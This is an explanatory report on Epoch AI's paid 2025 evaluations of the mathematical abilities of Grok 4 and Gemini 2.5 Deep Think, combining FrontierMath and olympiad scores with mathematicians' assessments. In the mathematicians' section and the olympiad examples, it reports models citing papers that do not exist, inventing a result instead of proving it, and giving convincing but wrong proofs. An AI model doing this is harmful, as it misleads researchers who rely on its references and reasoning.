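# Epoch AI's use of expert mathematicians alongside benchmark scores

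## The two 2025 reports and how they were made

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks how AI systems improve, what they cost and how people use them. Benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that give different models comparable scores, make up a large part of the recent work listed in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). In 2025 two AI companies, xAI and Google, each paid Epoch to assess the mathematical abilities of a new model. Greg Burnham, who by 2026 led Epoch's benchmarking team, wrote both reports. In each, he presented benchmark scores along with his own step-by-step reading of the model's solutions and comments from two professional mathematicians who had used the model.

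The first report concerns Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI unveiled on 9 July 2025, according to Axios's *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* came out soon afterwards, and in it Burnham discusses results from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for secondary-school students. The second report, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, concerns a Google model that uses an unusually large amount of computation on each question. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of the group's work on the subject, dates the report to 9 October 2025.

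### Purpose, design and limits

Burnham explained in the Grok 4 report that he wanted more than headline numbers because a score gives only the share of problems a model gets right, not how it solved them. Reading the solutions, he argued, can reveal signs of a new ability before scores change and can suggest which benchmarks to build next. He thought this mattered most where scores were already near the maximum, as on high-school competitions, where the most interesting thing left to learn was whether models would start to solve problems in more conceptual ways.

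For Grok 4, Burnham drew on published competition results, many of them from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on recent contest problems. He added some problems from his personal blog, including simple ones that leading models often got wrong. For Deep Think, Epoch ran all of FrontierMath, its own mathematics benchmark, and Burnham added selected problems from elsewhere, including two from the 2024 IMO that he posed ten times each.

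Epoch AI commissioned Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki to evaluate Grok 4, and Paata Ivanisvili and Dan Romik to evaluate Deep Think. They worked on material they knew well, which made them good judges of the answers. Ivanisvili used eight problems from his own research, and Romik, among other things, asked the model to find the mistakes in a graduate textbook he had written. But the two models were never given the same test. When Panova and Naskręcki praised Grok 4's handling of the literature and Ivanisvili faulted Deep Think's, Burnham called the contrast anecdotal because the people and the questions were different.

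Burnham could not fully test the models behind the two companies' most striking claims. xAI's best results came from Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers. He examined both Heavy and the standard Grok 4, but Heavy had no API, so software could not send it questions automatically. On the website, Heavy tended to search the web and often found write-ups of the problems Burnham wanted it to solve unaided. It could also take unpredictably long to reply, so Panova and Naskręcki used the standard Grok 4. Google had reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO with one version of Deep Think but released another, which it described as a variation of the first. Epoch AI tested the released version.

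In both reports, Burnham also listed abilities he had no way to assess: making interesting conjectures, generalising existing results, and applying a technique from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. In the second, he added that measuring these abilities would take new methods of evaluation. This is a large omission because all three are central to research mathematics. The mathematicians' sessions came closer to research than any benchmark did, but a few tasks per person could not measure how often a model does these things.

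### FrontierMath

In 2025 FrontierMath consisted of 350 problems that mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. Tiers 1–3 held 300 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and Tier 4 held 50 harder, research-level ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. For Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers did weeks of work in their own fields and then compressed the result into a single question, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

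Each problem has a short answer, usually a whole number or an exact formula. The model submits a small Python program that returns its answer. Epoch's software runs the program for up to 30 seconds and compares the output with the answer key. Only a match earns a point. Since the answers tend to be large integers or complicated expressions, guessing scores close to zero.

This makes FrontierMath a short-answer benchmark that grades only the final result. Grading hundreds of problems this way takes little effort, but a model can earn the point with an argument no mathematician would accept, for instance by computing a few small cases and extrapolating the pattern.

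Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private so that models can't learn the answers from training data. Only twelve are public, and the statistics in the Deep Think report cover only the other 338. Because the rest are private, Burnham could show very few worked examples from the benchmark, and readers have to take most of his account of FrontierMath solutions on trust.

### Testing Deep Think by hand

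Epoch normally runs FrontierMath through a scaffold, a program that lets a model execute Python code over many steps and then submit an answer. Deep Think had no API, so four Epoch evaluators typed the 350 problems into the Gemini app over several days. They used one fixed prompt and allowed a single turn. For each problem, they saved the response and the Python answer and took a screenshot showing that Deep Think mode was on, and a second evaluator checked this. They also set the app not to store the conversations or use them for training.

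When Deep Think returned nothing, the evaluators retried up to ten times. They stopped at the first response, so the retries did not give Deep Think a second attempt at problems it had answered incorrectly. It never responded to nine of the problems.

On nineteen problems, the model left out the Python snippet, duplicated it, or otherwise broke the formatting instructions. Epoch AI reviewed these responses by hand and gave credit for the nine that clearly contained the right answer, reasoning that it had required the Python format only for its own convenience. Eight of the nine were in Tiers 1–3, where they raised the score by about 3 percentage points to 29%. The other raised the Tier 4 score by about 2 points to 10%.

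Those scores are therefore not fully comparable with the ones Epoch obtained for other models. Deep Think could search the web from inside the app, while Epoch's scaffold offered no search. Search can help on FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Burnham wrote that search was probably why OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had solved 14 problems that no other model had. It is unclear how much search helped Deep Think, and on one of the olympiad problems it apparently did not search at all.

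### Who paid

Epoch begins both reports by naming the company that commissioned them, and states in each that it kept editorial control and that it offers such evaluations to developers as a service. A reader may still suspect that a paid evaluator will judge its client leniently.

The reports themselves give some reason to think otherwise. Burnham called some of the charts in xAI's launch post misleading. He told readers to disregard the higher scores xAI had reported on two competitions, the AIME and the HMMT, when Grok 4 could run Python. Contestants solve both by hand, and a short script can settle some of the hardest questions, such as one that asks how many triples of whole numbers satisfy a divisibility condition. He also objected that xAI had graded its own model's proofs on the USA Mathematical Olympiad without much transparency, though he noted that no company at the time met the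 standard he wanted. The report on Google's model is also critical. Its summary mentions false citations and a wrong answer to a grade-school word problem, and Burnham later calls Google's own figure for the model on the 2025 IMO, 61%, not particularly informative.

Epoch's editorial control covers what it writes, but not which models get this kind of scrutiny or what material the client hands over. The choice of models depends partly on who is willing to pay. xAI picked out its top-rated solutions to three of the olympiad problems, and Burnham analysed those.

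OpenAI's money raises a different difficulty, because OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and did not have it when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. By the time the arrangement became public, OpenAI had advertised a score of 25.2% for its o3 model, against a previous best of 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported a complaint that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* saw an obvious conflict of interest. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote of the benchmark's "collapse" and quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who had acknowledged that Epoch had not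 yet independently verified the o3 result.

Epoch conceded much of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It set out the terms of the contract, admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, and promised to withhold the solutions to some problems from OpenAI. By October 2025, OpenAI had the statements of all 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 247 of them. It also had the statements and solutions for 30 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. Other developers had only the public samples.

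If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has. Epoch AI reported no statistically significant difference. This is a weak test for Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI lacked only 53 of the solutions. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the two groups would have to differ by some 13 percentage points in a single run to reach the usual threshold for significance. The Tier 4 results are slightly more reassuring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 private problems at least once, and that five of those eight were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld. Leaked answers would tend to produce the opposite pattern, but eight problems is a very small sample.

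None of this could have raised the scores of Grok 4 or Deep Think, since xAI and Google had no access to the private problems. At most, it would have inflated the scores of the OpenAI models that Burnham compared them with. In the Grok 4 report, he left out the FrontierMath runs that OpenAI conducted itself.

### Corrections and saturation

Errors in the problems damaged the 2025 scores more than the funding did. When Epoch first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025 Burnham knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but used 10% as a cautious figure. OpenAI later found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch began an audit. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, screened the problems for suspected faults and mathematicians reviewed them, according to henry. Epoch AI said in a notice of 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath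 Tiers 1-4* that about a third of the problems had been flagged for fatal errors. On 12 June it released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

| | 2025 version | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Every FrontierMath score in the two reports comes from the uncorrected set. The errors probably lowered those scores, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the answer key is wrong. All the models were tested on the same faulty problems, so the errors should have affected comparisons between models less than the absolute scores.

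The benchmark's errors had a greater effect on estimates of how many problems the models could not solve. By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and Burnham guessed that unlimited attempts would not raise the figure above 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, he concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the day. Since roughly a third of the benchmark had fatal errors, much of that 20% may have been unanswerable as written.

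The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. On the corrected problems in version 2, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%. henry reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too high to be distinguished by their results on it.

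By then Epoch had turned to problems that nobody had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* collects 68 of them from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AI systems scored 0%.

Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was fairly close to his own.

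## What the scores showed and what reading the solutions added

Deep Think's scores of 29% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4 were both records in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's report, the model solved about half the problems in the easiest tier and a smaller share of each harder tier. Burnham wanted to know what had improved, but the scores didn't show that. Models reached some right answers through bad reasoning and others by very different methods. The scores also depended on the choice of problems, the number of attempts and the marking.

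### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The clearest example is a problem from the 2024 IMO about a snail named Turbo, who has to get from the top row to the bottom row of a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo moves between neighbouring cells. When he meets a monster, he goes back to the top row and starts a new attempt, remembering what he found in every cell he visited. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across, wherever the monsters are.

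Turbo needs at most 2023 attempts if he goes straight down one column after another, because one column has no monster. Surprisingly, the answer is 3. Two attempts can't be enough, since Turbo may meet a monster in the first cell he enters in row 2, and on his next attempt another in the first cell he enters in row 3. *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, by the US team's coach, Evan Chen (2024), gives a strategy that always works in three.

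On the first attempt, Turbo walks along row 2 until he finds its monster. If it isn't at either end of the row, he tries to go around it to the cells below, which are safe because no column has two monsters. Going around on either side takes him through one unexplored cell in row 3. Row 3 has only one monster, so at least one side is clear, and he has two attempts left to try them.

If the monster is at the left end of row 2, Turbo starts his second attempt in the second column and alternates one step down with one step right. If he meets no monster, he reaches the bottom. If he meets one, it is the only monster in its row, so every cell to its left is safe. On the third attempt he follows the same path but drops into that row one step early, walks to the left edge and goes down the first column, whose only monster is now above him. The same strategy works in mirror image if the first monster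 is at the right end. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q5* contains a computer-checked proof along these lines.

Burnham gave Deep Think the problem ten times. In four of those tries, it answered 3. Each time, it sent Turbo down two adjacent columns and then tried to prove that a third attempt must succeed, without describing the path. The strategy is invalid because Turbo can't zigzag between the monsters in the two columns if they are diagonally adjacent. In four other tries, Deep Think answered 2022, proposing to search the 2021 middle columns and win on the last attempt. That strategy can be made to work, although Deep Think didn't prove it and 2022 is far from the minimum. A short-answer benchmark would have given full credit for the four invalid strategies and none for the four workable ones.

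Epoch AI reported that Grok 4 had also reached the answer 3 several times in ten tries, by locating the monsters in two adjacent columns and planning to zigzag between them. Chen's notes explain why no such plan can succeed. On a large enough board, no fixed number of attempts guarantees finding monsters whose positions alone reveal a safe path. Turbo must also use the cells he remembers as safe, as he does on the staircase.

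Deep Think's answer of 3 may have come from its training data, since the problem was public before the model's knowledge cut-off. Burnham therefore took correct solutions to the 2024 problems as evidence only that a model could reproduce known results, though failures could still reveal limits in its reasoning.

The second 2024 problem was harder, and only 1% of contestants got full marks on it. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, either f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for one such function. The answer is 2. Deep Think answered 1 in nine of ten tries. In the tenth it took the non-trivial step of finding a function that gives two values, but it made up a result instead of proving that no function gives more. A marker who checked only the final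 answer would probably have accepted that try, even though none of the ten gave a valid proof. Burnham found correct partial work in some of the failed tries, including proofs that f(0) = 0 and that f never takes the same value twice.

The example from FrontierMath is about stack-sorting, a procedure that partly sorts a list. It takes the numbers in order and places each one on a stack, first moving any smaller numbers already on the stack to the output. At the end it empties the stack. The list 2, 3, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3, which has one descent, a place where a smaller number follows a larger one. To solve the problem, a model needs a formula by the mathematician Defant, apparently the one in *Troupes, Cumulants, and Stack-Sorting* (2020) for the average number of descents after sorting. Over all orderings of n − 1 numbers, that average is

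n × (3 − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/n!)) − 1.

Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula, though in Burnham's example it credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by computing small cases and guessing the general rule. With three numbers, the only ordering that doesn't come out fully sorted is 2, 3, 1, so the average is 1/6. With four numbers, it is 5/12. Computing enough of these values can reveal the pattern without showing why it holds.

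Burnham was impressed by the computation but noted that it avoided any deeper understanding of the subject. The problem was a variant of a public sample, created by a mistake in the original submission, and was more straightforward than most FrontierMath problems. Epoch designs the real problems to resist guessing from small cases, but outsiders can't check how often models still guess the answers that way.

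Deep Think also solved some problems in the way their authors intended. It answered five Tier 4 problems correctly, including one that no other developer's model had solved. Jonathan Novak, who wrote that problem, said the model's approach was identical to his own. He added that essentially the same argument can solve a fairly large class of problems, so the model had correctly applied a known technique rather than invented one.

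### Different routes to the same answer

Valid solutions can also differ in method. In one problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school contest, contestants rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° counterclockwise around the origin. They then find where the new curve crosses the original in the fourth quadrant, where x is positive and y is negative.

Before Deep Think, the models whose solutions Burnham had read all used the general formula for rotation, which turns the parabola into

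x² + 2√3xy + 3y² + 2√3x − 2y − 16 = 0.

Substituting y = x² − 4 gives a quartic equation, which they then solved:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

A shorter solution uses the parabola's symmetry about the y-axis. Reflecting the parabola in that axis leaves it unchanged, and reflecting it and then rotating it by 60° is the same as a single reflection in the line y = −√3x. The rotated parabola is therefore the mirror image of the original in this line, and the two must cross wherever the original meets the line. Setting x² − 4 = −√3x gives x² + √3x − 4 = 0, and the point in the fourth quadrant is ((√19 − √3)/2, (3 − √57)/2). The longer method reaches the same quadratic after much more algebra, since the quartic equals (x² + √3x − 4)(3x² − √3x − 10).

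Deep Think was the first model Burnham had seen take an approach closer to the shorter one. It used the fact that rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the origin, which kept the later calculations simple. This couldn't affect its score, because both methods lead to the same answer. The contest answer is a + b + c, where (a − √b)/c is the y-coordinate, and LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME I Problem 9* gives that sum as 62.

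Burnham found a similar difference on the geometry problem at the 2025 IMO. OpenAI's model placed the whole figure in coordinates, while Google's mostly used classical arguments, including several about quadrilaterals whose corners lie on a circle. Both solutions got full marks. Google may have trained its model on output from AlphaGeometry, its geometry system that doesn't use coordinates, but Burnham knew of no confirmation. He cautioned that the change might matter little if it was limited to this kind of geometry, and he found no other new approaches in Deep Think's work.

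One can fairly question whether the method matters if the answer is right, and Burnham himself defended what he called "grinds". Grok 4 was the first model tested by MathArena to solve a problem about the line through two random points in a regular hexagon. The human reference solution builds up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon, while Grok 4 set up a quadruple integral. Burnham thought a contestant would probably run out of time on the integral but considered it in some ways the more dependable method.

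Brute-force calculation works less well on problems that are hard to put into coordinates. One of the few contest problems that no model had solved by the time of the Grok 4 report involves cutting up a cardboard triangle, flipping some of the pieces and fitting them all into a new shape. The human solution needs only standard geometry and a system of equations, but using coordinates to work out where the corners end up takes a very long computation. Burnham thought this was why the models failed, but he expected larger models to solve the problem by the same method, without any new insight.

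### The choice of problems

Google, OpenAI and a smaller company, Harmonic, announced gold-medal results at the 2025 IMO. Their systems each got full marks on the first five problems and no marks on the sixth, for a score of 83%. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argued that the systems got the same score largely because of that year's problems. He relied on Chen's MOHS scale, which rates problems from 5 (very easy for an olympiad) to 50 ("brutal").

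| Problem | MOHS | Burnham's view of the problem | The AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight is enough | Long algebra in place of the insight |
| 2 | 20 | A long, uninteresting calculation | The same calculation |
| 3 | 25 | The obvious steps work | The usual human approach |
| 4 | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | The usual human approach |
| 5 | 15 | The obvious steps work | The usual human approach |
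| 6 | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction | No correct answer |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. This one had only one, which was exceptionally hard, and no problems rated between 25 and 50. AI had already solved problems in that range. In May 2025, Google announced that an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof system, which writes proofs in Lean, solved one rated 40, the problem about functions that Deep Think later failed ten times. The 83% score therefore showed only that the new systems' ability lay somewhere between 25 and 50. A contest with a problem rated 35 or 40 might have distinguished between them.

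For the same reason, Burnham learned little from the 61% Google reported for the released version of Deep Think. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 32% when it could choose the best of 32 attempts, with substantial partial credit on three of the five easier problems. Most of the room for improvement was on problems he thought needed no new ability.

Burnham's argument relies heavily on ratings of how hard the problems are for people, and problem 1 doesn't fit it well. The problem asks about lines that cover a triangular arrangement of points. A person can see that, in all but the smallest case, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen rated the problem's difficulty at 5, but no publicly available model solved it in MathArena's test. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved it, but they used paragraphs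 of algebra for a step that Chen explains in one sentence. Burnham called it perhaps the most interesting problem, and guessed that the systems had only needed more time to find a way around their lack of spatial intuition.

He did credit the gold-medal systems with greater reliability. They had one submission per problem, and their five proofs contained no logical gaps. That is an achievement for proofs written in ordinary language, which software could not check automatically.

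### Runs and marking

The FrontierMath scores depended on how many times Epoch AI ran each model. For its October 2025 study of repeated attempts, Epoch did 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the private problems in Tiers 1–3. It also had 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Burnham calculated pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N runs.

| Runs (N) | GPT-5 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
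| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher than ChatGPT agent on a single run and slightly lower after four. Gaps this small could be due to chance. But ChatGPT agent solved 14 problems that no other model did, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs and Deep Think solved two in a single run. Deep Think and GPT-5 both scored 29% on a single run, though they didn't solve all the same problems.

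The single-run score is more useful to someone who wants an answer to one question and can't check it. Burnham thought pass@N was a better guide to which problems later models would soon solve reliably, because a model that finds the right idea once in 32 runs is already capable of finding it.

GPT-5's gain in pass@N from doubling the number of runs shrank from about 5 points at the first doubling to 1.5 at the last, and Burnham estimated a limit just below 50%. Earlier evidence had suggested that each doubling might add a constant amount, in which case pass@N would eventually approach 100%. As a check, Burnham picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it on each 100 more times, but it solved none of them. He acknowledged that this can't distinguish a problem the model will never solve from one it would solve once in a thousand tries.

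Scores also depended on how a model was run. GPT-5 scored 25% with Epoch's usual limit on how much text a model could process, and 29% with a limit ten times as high. It had hit the original limit on only 3% of problems, so some of the difference was probably chance.

Marking decisions had effects of similar size, as when Epoch accepted nine badly formatted answers from Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026, before the much larger corrections of version 2, Epoch found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems. For one problem, the fault was in the grading software, and re-marking showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. Each Tier 4 problem is worth about 2 percentage points, and Deep Think's record rested on five problems.

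### What kinds of difficulty mattered

Burnham also looked for patterns in which problems Deep Think got right. The people who wrote the Tiers 1–3 problems had rated each one from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity it required. Epoch AI compared these ratings with the model's results.

| What the authors rated | Correlation with Deep Think's results | p-value |
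|---|---|---|
| Precise execution | −0.24 | below 0.00001 |
| Background knowledge | −0.22 | below 0.00001 |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 0.07 |

Deep Think did worse on problems that demanded more knowledge or more precision. The link with creativity was much weaker and could be due to chance. Burnham saw the same pattern in most models. He concluded that better knowledge of the relevant mathematics and a better ability to carry out the related computations best explained Deep Think's progress.

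This is plausible, but the correlations are weak support for it. They show which problems were hard for one model, but explaining progress requires comparing that model with earlier ones. Even the two stronger correlations are low, which Burnham attributed to the difficulty of rating such qualities consistently. The faulty problems that Epoch later corrected would have added more noise.

Creativity is particularly hard to rate because knowledge can replace it. A problem that requires its author to invent something may be routine for a model that has read the right paper. One FrontierMath contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

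### The 2026 defence of benchmarks

Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski defended benchmarks in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast episode from May 2026. Burnham argued that a good score predicts good performance on similar tasks, unless the developer has cheated by training on the test, but that it is a mistake to expect more. His example was GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that are difficult even for experts from neighbouring fields. A model that does well on it can answer other self-contained questions of that kind, but may not be able to do a scientist's job.

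It is easier to read too much into a score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer who chose by overall score would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

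Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks were worth having but was less comfortable with Burnham's rule, because it is hard to say which tasks count as similar. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of the GPQA questions correctly, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than followed. He accepted that he had been naive but also suspected that long, messy real-world work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

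On the Turbo problem, Deep Think found the answer, 3, four times but never proved that three attempts suffice, though both are parts of the same question. In mathematics, success on one task may therefore predict success only on very similar tasks. A FrontierMath score is good evidence of how often a model will find a checkable answer to a problem of the same kind, but much weaker evidence of whether it can supply the proof, which a mathematician would usually need.

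Burnham's remedy was to build benchmarks from tasks people already care about. His example was FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch's collection of unsolved research questions, where a correct solution is valuable to some mathematician even if it doesn't help predict performance on the next problem.

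## What the mathematicians reported after using the models

The four commissioned mathematicians asked the models to explain a theory, summarise a paper, check a textbook and survey an unsolved problem, among other things. Few of these tasks have a short answer that a program could check, so the mathematicians' comments cover what a FrontierMath score does not measure, such as whether a model's references exist and how hard its mistakes are to spot.

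### Grok 4: good searches, weak proofs

Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki had both used other language models extensively for mathematics, and they largely agreed about Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, they thought it was excellent at finding relevant literature but not good enough at proofs for research.

Naskręcki asked Grok 4 to explain how to compute the étale cohomology of curves, a way of attaching algebraic invariants to geometric objects. It drew all the relevant steps from the literature, and he thought the result would be a great starting point for a new researcher. He also gave it a related calculation for a torus, which he called "not super hard" but "particularly involved", and it eventually pieced the calculation together after consulting the web. Grok 4 included much more of the relevant literature than Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and Naskręcki said he might turn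 to it first when starting a search in a field.

Panova gave Grok 4 a problem related to her research. It found formulas online "which even experts might not know about" but then miscalculated the final answer. A short-answer benchmark would have given it no credit, though a specialist who can redo the calculation may well find the formulas more valuable than the answer.

Both mathematicians were much more critical of Grok 4's proofs. Panova found it especially weak in her own speciality, algebraic combinatorics, where it didn't give the detail a working mathematician needs. It often tried induction whether or not it suited the problem. It also skipped over what she called "soft" arguments, which are rigorous but mostly in words rather than equations. Naskręcki had to coax it into justifying its conclusions, and then often found the reasoning "full of gaps". MathArena's graders noticed a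 similar problem at the 2025 IMO, where many of Grok 4's responses gave a final answer with no argument.

Naskręcki was more worried by wrong proofs that looked very convincing, because they can seriously sidetrack a mathematician. Panova had the same complaint, and added that people are often more upfront when they don't have a correct answer. Benchmarks score all wrong answers the same, but in research a plausible error may take hours to find, whereas an obvious one wastes little time.

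When Grok 4 got stuck on very hard problems, Naskręcki saw it start searches in many directions with "no clear policy or strategizing". Panova saw it follow many dead ends on "camouflaged" problems, whose wording hides the subject they belong to. Naskręcki suggested letting the user step in and guide the search.

### Deep Think: useful help, doubtful references

Paata Ivanisvili discussed his eight research problems with Deep Think, often at length. Epoch AI reports that on six of them the model cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the results it was cited for. It once wrongly attributed a counterexample to two of Ivanisvili's collaborators, a mistake he could spot easily but an outsider might miss. He concluded that someone would have to check every reference by hand.

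Ivanisvili put the same problems to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and found its references substantially better than Deep Think's. This comparison is more informative than most of the mathematicians' comments because the same person tested both models on the same problems. He thought Deep Think broadly matched the other leading models on the mathematics itself. It summarised one of his highly technical papers well, including the main ideas and omitting less relevant details. For a recently solved problem, it outlined a plausible strategy and correctly identified the main obstacle. Ivanisvili doubted that its ideas for overcoming the obstacle would work, but he still considered the outline meaningful progress.

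He also wrote that in several tests the model had found the real difficulty in an argument "without drifting into confident nonsense". The model had given false references in six of eight cases, so he seems to have judged its reasoning separately from its citations. A single score for reliability would not show that difference.

Dan Romik had Deep Think check his textbook. Many of the errors it listed weren't real, apparently because it had misread the PDF, but it also found inconsistent notation over several pages and, more impressively, a logical error in the commentary on a proof. An author can tolerate false alarms that are quick to dismiss, so Deep Think could be useful for checking a textbook even at an error rate that would be unacceptable in a proof.

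Deep Think also solved a couple of the book's exercises, including one that required a diagram of the geometry of complex logarithms. Romik then asked for a proof of a lemma in number theory that he only roughly understood. Deep Think proved it correctly and explained how the conclusion would change under weaker assumptions.

Romik's two hardest questions were in the style of FrontierMath Tier 4. Deep Think solved the first by connecting it to known techniques and applying them heuristically, without a full justification. It failed the second, which needed more original thinking. Romik was amazed that OpenAI's older o3-mini had solved that one. One problem isn't enough to rank the two models, but it shows that a newer model with higher scores may fail a problem that an older one solved.

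Finally, Romik asked for a report on a famous open problem in number theory, covering the approaches that had failed and those that might be promising. He thought the report would help a mathematician who was considering working on the problem. It cited a recent paper he hadn't known about but contained no original ideas for solving the problem. Overall, he was impressed by Deep Think's resourcefulness but thought it lacked "the originality and deep reasoning capabilities of a good human mathematician".

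Jonathan Novak's remark about his Tier 4 problem, which Deep Think solved using Novak's own method, fits this description. Burnham suggested in a note that most human mathematical reasoning might also consist of applying known techniques in this way.

### Where the accounts conflict

Ivanisvili and Romik disagreed about Deep Think's references. Romik found them accurate in the two tasks where the report mentions them, the lemma and the survey. Burnham's examples are closer to Ivanisvili's experience. Deep Think credited the wrong paper for the stack-sorting formula. When Burnham asked about the source, it named the right paper but the wrong journal, and gave two links that didn't work. It also often made up citations to support false statements in its attempts at the olympiad problem about functions.

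The choice of questions might explain the difference. Romik asked about a lemma and a famous problem, which other mathematicians have probably written about at length, while Ivanisvili asked about his own research, on which the literature may be much smaller. Chance might also explain it. Six failures in eight tasks give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97% for the true failure rate. Two tasks in a row would have accurate references about 6% of the time if the failure rate were 75%, and about 42% of the time if it were 35%.

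More comments of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because each model had only two reviewers, who asked different questions and had no common marking scheme. Ivanisvili's six cases include papers that don't exist and real papers that don't contain the claimed result, and another reviewer might have treated the second kind as a minor error. Nor did anyone define how much help a model had to give to count as a good research assistant.

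All four mathematicians found the models useful for working with known mathematics, and the reports contain no example of an original idea from either model. Their agreement on these points is more convincing because they started from such different questions.

### Reading the reasoning itself

A few months earlier, Epoch had run a larger study of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. It asked 14 mathematicians to analyse 29 of the model's reasoning traces on FrontierMath problems. A reasoning trace is the text the model generates while working towards an answer, and it can show guesses and abandoned ideas that a finished solution leaves out. According to Fedotov (2025), in *Paperwatch 11.06.2025*, OpenAI provided the raw traces rather than summaries.

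The mathematicians found that the model could generally understand a problem and find the right theorems, and they didn't think it had simply memorised the solutions. It experimented readily with quick calculations and short programs. But it sometimes made a conjecture and then used it without proving it, and it didn't always reproduce formulas accurately. Epoch called it an "erudite vibes-based reasoner", less creative and less formal than a professional mathematician. thezvi's *AI #120* quotes one of the 14, who compared it to "a keen graduate student" who has read widely and can name many results but hasn't absorbed them.

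This larger group looked at different evidence but gave much the same picture as the four commissioned mathematicians gave of Grok 4 and Deep Think. Fedotov wondered whether training was responsible. If developers reward a model only for the right answer in the right format, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

Naskręcki later looked for where such reasoning fails. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, an undated report he generated with Anthropic's Claude Code, he analysed eleven attempts by an unnamed model at a Tier 4 problem he had written. He divided the solution into seven steps and gave one point for each step the model found and half a point for each step it partly found.

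Only one of the eleven attempts produced the right answer, and it earned all seven points. The others averaged 2.2. Every attempt at least partly found the first two steps, but only the successful one fully found the last, a symmetry that simplifies the calculation. Three attempts extrapolated from small cases and overestimated the answer by 6.4% to 6.8%.

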